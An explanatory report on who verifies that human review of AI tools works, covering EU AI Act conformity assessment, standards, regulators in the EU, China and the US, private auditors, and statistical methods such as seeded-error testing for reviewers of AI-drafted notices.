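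The press office could apply the same idea to its notices. Suppose software selects the 200 riskiest of the 1,000 drafts, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. Staff spend twice as long on each draft as before and catch 75% of the errors in them. They correct 30 errors, so 20 get through instead of 26, and the work takes half as long as reading 800 drafts did. If the 200 selected drafts contain only 20 of the errors, staff correct 15 and 35 get through.

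## Who checks that the step exists and works

A press office can calculate from its own records how many wrong deadlines its staff catch, but it may never do so, and it has little reason to publish a bad result. Anyone else must rely on the product's developer, an outside certifier, a regulator, a state attorney general or a private auditor to verify it.

Suppose the tool that summarises job applications often leaves out qualifications such as the forklift licence, and recruiters rarely notice. Which of these verifiers would find out?

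### Developers that assess themselves

In the EU, the first check is conformity assessment, in which a developer shows that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which procedure applies to which high-risk product. For hiring, education, law enforcement and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the developer follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI, which involves no outside body.

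Under Annex VI, the developer first checks that its quality management system, meaning its internal rules for designing, testing and monitoring products, complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the product meets the requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. Finally, it checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.

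The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures that the product needs. For the summary tool, this could describe the links to the CV, the list of unused passages and the button that discards a summary. An employee probably only needs to confirm that these features exist and work as described. None of the three steps requires anyone to watch a recruiter use the features.

Self-assessment still has some value. The developer knows the product best and must keep the file for ten years, so a regulator can later compare it with the product. But nobody outside the company has to read the file before the tool goes on sale. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, with no later surveillance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the developer is usually the first to judge whether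 a change is substantial.

### When an outside body has to look

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. On the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as face matching, can require a notified body. Their developers may choose self-assessment if they fully apply European standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise they must use the Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

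Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence, and runs its own tests if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. After approval, it continues to audit the developer and can withdraw the certificate. Jacobs and colleagues consider this continuing surveillance essential, because a system that learns or behaves unpredictably may pass an inspection and get worse later.

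Annex VII audits also cover the developer's monitoring after sale, so the notified body can see how customers use the product. The hiring tool never goes through Annex VII, so these audits don't help the warehouse applicant. If it were audited this way, and employers had reported that recruiters kept missing the same kind of omission, an auditor could find those reports in the developer's files.

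The developer pays the notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. A public accreditation body normally checks these bodies' competence and impartiality, which limits the problem. Jacobs and colleagues find the competence requirements largely adequate, although they work for Germany's accreditation body, which is part of the system they are judging.

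For AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, the developer instead uses the procedure in the law for that product, and the assessor adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Many of these procedures predate the Act and examine the product but not the organisation behind it. In its 2025 Omnibus proposal, the European Commission wanted to add an audit of the organisation but drop the Act's provisions on examining the documentation and testing the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that some products could then pass without anyone testing the AI itself.

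They also found that custom-made software that informs a diagnosis could fall outside the high-risk rules, including the duty to design in human oversight, even though a mistake could kill the patient. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if the device needs an outside assessment, and most custom-made devices don't, even in the higher risk classes.

### The unfinished European standard

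An assessor needs to know what "effectively oversee" means in practice, and a European standard is supposed to explain it. The European Commission has requested standards on human oversight, among other areas, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a finished standard, a developer that follows it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not.

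Work on the standards is late. *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), describes an earlier draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The comment period for that draft closed in November 2024. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) set up a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed standards to skip the final formal vote, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026.

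Human oversight now has its own draft standard. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The drafters still have to address the comments, and the Commission has to accept the result, so the end-of-year target looks difficult to meet. The quality management standard is further along and has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A developer can therefore already use a recognised standard for its internal procedures, but not for the oversight step.

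According to the table of contents published by DIN, the draft sorts oversight measures into review after the event, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. It also covers how quickly a person has to react, what happens when overseers have too much to do, and how to disregard, override or reverse an output. For remote biometric identification, it includes technical measures to stop the release of unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

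The most important clause for the warehouse applicant is "Testing for automation bias". If it requires developers to test people as well as software, self-assessment could reveal that recruiters miss most omissions. But that clause and the one on awareness of automation bias fit on a single page, which leaves little room for a detailed test with a pass mark.

The delay affects assessors in different ways:

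- A developer that assesses itself has to interpret Article 14 and then check its product against its own interpretation.
- A developer of biometric systems cannot use the self-assessment option until the necessary standards exist, so more of these products will go to notified bodies.
- Notified bodies will have no common test for human oversight, and two of them could reach different conclusions about the same product.

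The high-risk rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027, which leaves time to finish the standard. But developers are already designing products, and those who follow the draft may have to change them later.

Outsiders also have difficulty following how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because the standard may in practice determine how well oversight has to work, which legislators left open.

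### Market surveillance authorities

A market surveillance authority is a public regulator that checks products already on the EU market. Taxpayers fund it, so its income doesn't depend on the developer. It usually investigates late, after a complaint or on its own initiative, when recruiters may have used the tool for months.

Under the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, make unannounced inspections and obtain products under a false identity. The AI Act extends these powers to deployers, so an inspector could visit the employer, examine the logs and watch recruiters work through applications. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can order corrections or take it off the market. An inspector could discover that recruiters are failing to notice the omissions, but the authority has no duty to check for this.

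The same system already applies to the labelling rules in Article 50. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authority. For example, a resident might see the contaminated well in the water company's report and suspect that nobody checked the news site's AI-written article. The authority could then ask the publisher to show that a person had reviewed the article.

The responsible regulator depends on who made the product and who used it. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the company's duties to tell users they are dealing with an AI and to mark the system's output. A newspaper that publishes ChatGPT's text normally answers to a national authority.

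The authority's checks also depend on whether the company signed the Code of Practice on labelling. If it did, regulators will focus on whether it follows the Code, and they may count compliance in its favour when setting a fine. Other companies have to justify their own measures and can expect more requests for information.

This saves work for everyone, but it leads the regulator to check procedures rather than results. A newspaper could have every measure that the Code requires and still have editors who miss most wrong figures. To find that out, the regulator would have to compare a sample of articles with their sources.

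The fines can be large:

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Breaking the labelling rules in Article 50 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaking the developer's or deployer's duties for high-risk systems, once they apply | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Giving an authority or notified body false, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
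| An EU institution breaking Article 50 | €750,000 |

As in the news site's case, small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts. If the maker of the summary tool is a small firm with a turnover of €10 million, it could be fined up to €300,000 for poor oversight design and up to €100,000 for misleading the authority about that design.

### China's security assessments

China also has companies assess themselves, but they must send the result to a regulator. This applies to chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction. The final rules, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, require a security assessment when a company:

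- launches such a service or adds such functions to an existing one
- uses new technology that changes the service in a major way
- has more than 1 million registered users or more than 100,000 monthly active users
- runs a service with risks that may affect national security or the public interest

Regulators can also request an assessment at any time. Since every launch triggers one, the user thresholds mainly make a company repeat the assessment once its service has grown.

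The report goes to the cyberspace office of the company's province. It must cover how the company identifies users in extreme situations, responds to emergencies and manages interventions. Other required topics include training data, how long people use the service, protection of minors and elderly users, and complaint handling.

The provincial office reviews these reports in writing every year. If a company has not done the assessment properly, the office must order a new one, and it may inspect the premises if it considers this necessary. Companies must also file information about their algorithms under older rules, and regulators verify those filings annually. App stores check that companies have completed both the assessment and the filing for their companion apps.

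After a safety incident, regulators can summon the company's legal representative, according to City-Yuwa's translation. They can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000, by Latham & Watkins' conversion) if it refuses to correct a problem or its violation is serious. They can impose a higher fine, up to 200,000 yuan, only if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

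Chinese regulators thus receive a description of the safeguards without having to ask, whereas a European regulator may never see the file on a hiring tool. But the measures set no minimum share of suicidal users whom the software must detect, and no deadline for the company to respond. A report could describe a sensible procedure for the student who says late at night that she is going to kill herself, even if the company doesn't call her mother until morning. An inspector could discover the delay by examining old cases or sending a test message, but the annual review is done on paper.

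### State attorneys general

In the United States, the verifier is often a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Taxpayers pay for the work. An attorney general can typically demand company records and ask a court for penalties or an order to stop a practice, but does not approve products before they go on sale.

The Texas attorney general's office, for example, investigated Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the office concluded was probably inaccurate. In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figures.

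The office could investigate because the company had published a number. If Pieces had promised only that doctors stay "in the loop", investigators would have had much less to test. State consumer protection laws already prohibit misleading claims about products, which is another reason to make developers publish a catch rate.

Attorneys general also enforce many other laws, and most have few staff who can evaluate AI. They tend to act on complaints, and the warehouse applicant can't complain about an omission nobody has told them about.

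### Private auditors

A private auditor sees what the contract allows. A company could ask the auditor to spend a week with its recruiters, or only to read the manual. The audited company normally pays for the audit. The auditor can report problems or refuse to certify the product, but cannot order changes.

A legally required audit can leave out human oversight, as New York City's law on hiring software does. Since July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them. The law does not require anyone to check whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes.

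The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so an employer can decide that its recruiters have enough influence to make an audit unnecessary, and the tool may then go unexamined. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't apply to them.

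### Licensed independent verifiers

Some lawmakers want the government to license private verifiers. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. Later state bills call such bodies independent verification organisations. The non-profit Fathom promotes this model.

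The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants outside auditing to become routine for the companies that build the most advanced models. It works on standards and policy and does not carry out audits itself. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit can tell how much access the auditor had and how much confidence the result deserves. Such levels would also help with audits of human oversight, because an auditor who had only read the manual could not present the result as equivalent to one based on a week of observation. However, AVERI focuses mainly on the safety and security of the leading AI companies rather than on individual oversight steps, such as a recruiter reading a CV.

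The case for licensing private verifiers is that governments struggle to hire people who can test AI systems, and a legislature can't rewrite its tests each time the products change. Specialised private bodies could hire the testers and update the tests, while the state checks the verifiers instead of every product. Legal protection would give developers a reason to volunteer for verification, and a good verifier would learn from many products which kinds of oversight fail.

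If the maker of the summary tool chooses and pays its verifier, the verifier has a conflict of interest, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for ratings that proved far too high. The state could reduce the conflict by collecting the fees and assigning the verifiers. Licensing verifiers and revoking the licences of those who do bad work would help less, because the state would have to discover the bad work first.

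The legal protection could also leave victims worse off. Suppose a hospital's AI tool drafts a reply that approves ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, a doctor sends it unchanged, and the patient has a serious bleed. If a certificate blocks the patient's claim against the developer, the patient may have to pursue the doctor alone. Green's complaint that oversight rules shift the blame to the reviewer would apply here too. A weaker protection, which the patient could overcome by showing that the developer had been careless, would be easier to justify, and it would be fairer still if the developer also had to disclose the test results behind the certificate.

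The third objection, that there are no agreed tests, is the most serious for human oversight. Suppose one verifier plants 20 obvious omissions in the summaries and recruiters catch 16. Another plants 20 subtle ones, and the same recruiters catch six. The first verifier could honestly report a catch rate of 80% and the second 30%, so the developer would prefer the first. Verifiers with easy tests would then win more business until the state set a common minimum standard.

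A certificate issued to the developer also cannot cover how employers use the product, and their recruiters may have far less time per applicant than in the test. Like a published catch rate, the certificate should state the workload at which it is valid, and a verifier should be able to visit employers to check their workloads. Otherwise, certification will probably improve the developer's documentation more than it improves how carefully recruiters review applicants.

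### Who reads documents and who watches people

| Verifier | What it mainly sees | When | Who pays | What it can order | Does it watch reviewers at work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under Annex VI | Its own procedures and documentation | Before sale and after major changes | Developer | Changes to its own product | Only if it chooses to |
| Notified body | Documentation, procedures and test results | Before sale, then in audits | Developer | Nothing directly, but can refuse or withdraw a certificate | Not required, though it can request more tests |
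| EU market surveillance authority | Documentation and logs | Usually after sale | Taxpayers | Corrections, withdrawal and fines | It can, during an inspection |
| Chinese provincial cyberspace office | The company's assessment report | Every year | Taxpayers | A new assessment | It may inspect on site |
| State attorney general | Complaints and company records | Usually after a suspected violation | Taxpayers | Little directly, but can ask a court for penalties or an order | Rarely |
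| Private auditor | Whatever the contract covers | As agreed | Usually the audited company | Nothing | Only if the contract includes it |

All six work mainly from documents, and none has a clear duty to observe reviewers. Documents can show that the recruiter had a manual, an afternoon of training and a button to discard the summary. But they can't show whether recruiters catch missing licences unless someone has already measured that.

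The employer is best placed to check that the step works, because it has the recruiters, the applications and the logs, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. To address this conflict of interest, a market surveillance authority could require the employer to run a test with planted omissions, choose the omissions itself, and send an inspector on the day of the test. It would not need to station inspectors in personnel departments.

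## How to test whether a review step works

An inspector can measure how well recruiters catch omissions in summaries of job applications by planting some and counting how many the recruiters find. A manual cannot show this. There are easier ways to test a review step, but most establish only that the step exists.

A county health department, for example, might use an AI tool to draft public health notices from laboratory reports and official guidance. The laboratory finds bacteria in the water of three districts, but the draft boil-water notice covers only two of them. An employee has to review the draft before the department issues it.

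The table lists six methods, starting with the one that shows least about whether this employee would notice.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the specification | Someone planned a workable step | Whether the developer built it |
| Inspecting the product | The controls work | Whether anybody uses them |
| Analysing logs | What reviewers clicked, and when | Whether they paid attention |
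| Observing users | How people check, and where the design misleads them | How often they miss errors in ordinary work |
| Seeding errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Measuring harm after release | Which errors reached the public | Errors that nobody has discovered yet |

### Documents, controls and logs

Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for successful oversight that work well as questions about a specification. Does the reviewer have the laboratory report? Would a missing district stand out on the screen? Does the reviewer know enough to see why it matters? Can the reviewer hold the notice back? Is there time to do so before the deadline? A single "no" is a good reason to send the design back without further tests. Answering "yes" to all five proves only that the plan is sensible.

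A tester inspects the product by giving it a report with three districts and trying everything a reviewer might need to do. The tester opens the source, corrects the draft, rejects it, and checks that the rejected notice stays off the website. Indicator tested platforms in a similar way by uploading files it knew were synthetic. An inspection takes an afternoon and will find a broken button, but it doesn't show how a tired employee would use the review step.

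Logs of real work are usually used to measure the time reviewers spend on each item and the shares they edit and reject. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two employees reviewed an AI agent's findings about the impact of ten researchers' work, and opened the source of each finding before they accepted, edited or rejected it. The study also recorded their reasons for rejection and anything they added. Additions are worth counting in the health department too, because a reviewer would correct the omission of the third district by adding it.

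But a log records only clicks, so a reviewer who checked the text and one who didn't can leave identical entries. One reviewer might open the boil-water notice, take a phone call for six minutes, fix a comma and approve it. Another might spend the six minutes comparing the districts with the laboratory report, find them all correct, fix the same comma and approve it.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like control but have little effect. To detect them, it suggests examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and reports of near misses. An auditor who checks 50 rejected drafts against their sources can tell whether the reviewers had good reasons to reject them, which the rejection rate alone cannot show.

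Managers can also use logs to spot changes in how reviewers work. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer that thought too highly of the drafter checked less, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The reviewer was an AI model, so the result is weak evidence about people. Still, if the health department's reviewers halve their checking time after a model update, a manager should find out why.

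### Watching people use the product

Watching reviewers work can show why they miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. An employee in the health department would make the same mistake by checking the spelling, the tone and the phone number without ever opening the laboratory report.

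Medical device makers have long experience with such tests. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) nonbinding guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how they should show that people can use a device without serious errors. The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause serious harm. It then watches representative users perform all of them with the final design, under realistic conditions such as dim light, alarms or interruptions.

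Several of the rules would suit AI products. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, except in rare cases. Participants get the same training as real users, and the test should come some time after the training because people forget what they have learned. Participants are not allowed to think aloud, since that would change how they work. Observers record "close calls", in which a user makes a mistake but recovers in time. Afterwards they interview each participant, who may not have noticed any mistakes.

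The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If communications officers and doctors both review health notices but look for different things, the test needs at least 30 people. The recommendation of 15 comes from a study of 60 software users, in which random groups of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. Some groups of five found only 55%.

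If a problem affects 10% of users, a test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance of revealing it, since the chance that none of them runs into it is 0.9^15, or about 21%. For a problem that affects 3% of users, the chance of revealing it is only 37%. These figures assume that every user is equally likely to have the problem, which the FDA points out is not true.

Fifteen people are enough to find most design faults but far too few to measure a catch rate. Even if all 15 notice the missing district, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The FDA therefore treats these tests as mainly qualitative and sets no numerical pass mark. According to slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, manufacturers had tried to game numerical targets by claiming to have beaten them without explaining the risk from the remaining failures.

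A pass mark for human review can be misleading, because a team that catches 95% of errors may still miss every notice with a missing district. Testers should therefore report the catch rate and explain each serious miss.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have tested baggage screeners for decades by planting fake threats in their real work. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button. The machine then shows whether the threat was fake, and if it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener doesn't press the button when a fake threat is present, the machine displays a message that they missed it.

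The projection measures the hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener finds. It also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and it makes threats less rare, which should counteract the prevalence effect.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published analysis. It covers about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners over four years at one European airport, where 2.9% of bags contained a projection. It also includes the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

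Screeners whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected threats, so a score of 90% on projected threats does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real ones.

Individual scores were also noisy. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projections per screener to form a first impression or compare groups. When a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard, which took 214 projections on average to meet.

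The hit rate rose over the four years, but it is unclear whether screeners became better at finding threats or learned to recognise the stored images. Some images also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images, and 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. However, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that without badly aligned images, the miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

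Punishment can distort the scores more. One Italian airport security company began to penalize guards who found fewer than 80% of the projected threats in a month by cutting their pay or making them work unpaid extra hours. Around the same time, the image library began to include everyday items such as nail files. Guards responded by pressing the button for nearly every bag, which protected their scores but slowed the queue. They continued after the company dropped the penalties. A health department that counted only the errors its reviewers caught could similarly teach them to object to everything, so a test must also count false alarms.

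### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose the department wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its reviewers catch at least 90% of errors. It can do this by seeding 29 errors, if the reviewers catch all of them. If their true catch rate were exactly 90%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. With 28 errors the chance would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

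A single miss raises the requirement to 46 errors, because the calculation must now include all the ways of missing exactly one:

0.9^46 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45 ≈ 4.8%

The department must set the number of permitted misses in advance. If it plans for 29 errors and then adds 17 more after seeing a miss, it has given itself a second chance to pass and can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Small tests are also hard on good reviewers, as the last two columns show.

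| Misses allowed | Seeded errors needed | Chance of passing if the true catch rate is 95% | Chance of passing if it is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% | 93% |

Catching five seeded errors in a row is enough to show a catch rate of at least 50%. Showing at least 80% takes 14 in a row, and showing at least 99% takes 299. These numbers are based on the assumptions that one catch does not make the next more likely and that the seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones.

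A tester who plants only wrong numbers could get a high catch rate from reviewers who would never notice an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

### A test plan for the notice tool

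The plan below is for a department with four reviewers. It would work much the same whether the department, an auditor or a regulator ran it.

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Specification and product | A tester confirms that reviewers can open every source, and can correct, hold or reject a draft |
| Observation | The developer watches 15 communications officers and 15 doctors from several departments |
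| Sample | 760 drafts in a test copy of the tool, 190 for each of the four reviewers, with their normal time limits |
| Seeded errors | 76, at most one per draft: 19 omissions, 19 wrong numbers or dates, 19 wrong places or groups of people, and 19 instructions that contradict official guidance |
| What counts as a catch | The reviewer corrects the error, or holds the notice because of it |
| Pass mark | At most 3 misses, and at most 34 false alarms among the 684 correct drafts (5%) |
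| Serious misses | The department investigates every miss that could have made someone ill, even if the team passes |
| Retest | Before each model update goes live, with new errors |
| After release | Someone other than the reviewer checks a random tenth of published notices against their sources |

At five minutes per draft, the test takes about 63 hours. That is 16 hours for each reviewer, or two hours a week for eight weeks. The department could save time by putting errors in every second draft, but reviewers would then expect them and look harder. Even one in ten is probably more than they see in real work, so the test will somewhat overstate how well they catch errors. The drafts should come from other departments' old notices, which the reviewers won't remember, and a specialist must first check that the 684 drafts meant to be correct contain no errors.

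The 90% standard is a choice rather than a legal requirement. If 5% of the tool's drafts contain an error and staff read all of them, a 90% catch rate would let through about two errors a year in 400 notices. Many teams would fail the test. Reviewers who did only as well as the doctors answering patients' messages would miss about 50 of the 76. If its reviewers failed, the department could limit the tool to low-risk notices, such as clinic opening hours, while the developer improves the display. If most of the misses are omissions, a sensible first change would be to list the passages that the draft did not use.

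A pass reflects only the team's average performance on this mixture of errors, so one careless reviewer could go unnoticed among three good ones. The evidence is also weaker for each kind of error. Even if the team catches all 19 omissions, that shows only that its catch rate for omissions is about 85% or higher.

Model updates take the most work to test, because a new model may make different mistakes. AESIA advises paying special attention to training when a new version arrives. The department should first run the new model on a fixed set of old laboratory reports and note its errors. If it now invents phone numbers, the next test should include invented phone numbers.

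The department could then run a shorter test of 29 errors in 290 drafts, which takes about 24 hours of staff time, and repeat the full test only if someone misses an error. This saves work but gives the team two chances to pass, so a team that catches exactly 90% of errors would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The department also needs a contract that lets it keep the old model until the test is over. If the developer changes the model every two weeks without notice, no test result will stay valid for long.

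After release, the department records the errors that reached the public. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI-generated research and development work, including what kind of review each output had, how serious the defects were and how long they took to discover. Recording the discovery time distinguishes a missing district that a resident reports within an hour from one that the department finds in an audit three months later.

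These checks build up evidence slowly. Checking a tenth of 400 notices a year gives 40 checks, and if all 40 are clean, they show only that fewer than about 7% of published notices contain errors. According to *Counting the Bandages*, the number of correct drafts in a row needed before reviews of a type of notice can stop is three divided by the acceptable error rate. If the department would accept an error in one notice out of 100, an auditor needs to check about 300 drafts of that type in a row and find them all correct.

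### Where the tests can mislead or do harm

People who know that they are being tested usually try harder. The four reviewers will know, because they must log in to a test copy of the tool. Airports reduce this problem by testing all the time, so that the test becomes part of the job. European Union aviation security rules (2023) forbid the machine from giving any sign that a projected threat is coming. A health department can't copy this easily. If it planted an error in 3% of its 400 real notices, it would get 12 results a year and need more than six years to reach 76.

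The test should also account for fatigue. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Short, quiet test sessions will miss this effect, so some of the 190 drafts should arrive in the middle of a busy afternoon.

Seeded errors may also be unlike real ones. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that much of the research on overseeing AI uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The best source of realistic errors is the tool itself. If the department keeps the tool's first drafts, it can reuse mistakes the AI has made, including some that reviewers missed. An outsider should check that the seeded errors look natural. In Britain, the defence technology company QinetiQ describes in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image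 Projection (TIP)* how it does this for the aviation authorities by reviewing the image libraries that airport companies use.

The worst outcome is that the department publishes a seeded error. A false instruction in a notice is real text that someone can copy, send or post, unlike a projected gun, which was never in the bag and disappears from the screen. Software that blocks the release of seeded errors can fail, as Draft One's safeguards did, and the risk isn't worth taking when an error in a notice could make people ill. The department should keep seeded errors in the test copy, put a visible test mark on every page and disconnect the publish button.

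The test also records each employee's mistakes. The EU's airport rules require screeners to log in with a personal identifier, and the system must be able to store their individual results for at least 12 months. Airports can base their decisions on hundreds of projections per person, but the health department would have only 19 errors per reviewer, far too few to tell a weak reviewer from an unlucky one. The department should give individual results only to the reviewer concerned, report the team's total to everyone else, and promise in writing not to use the scores for pay or discipline. Otherwise its reviewers will have the same reason as the Italian guards to press the button every time.
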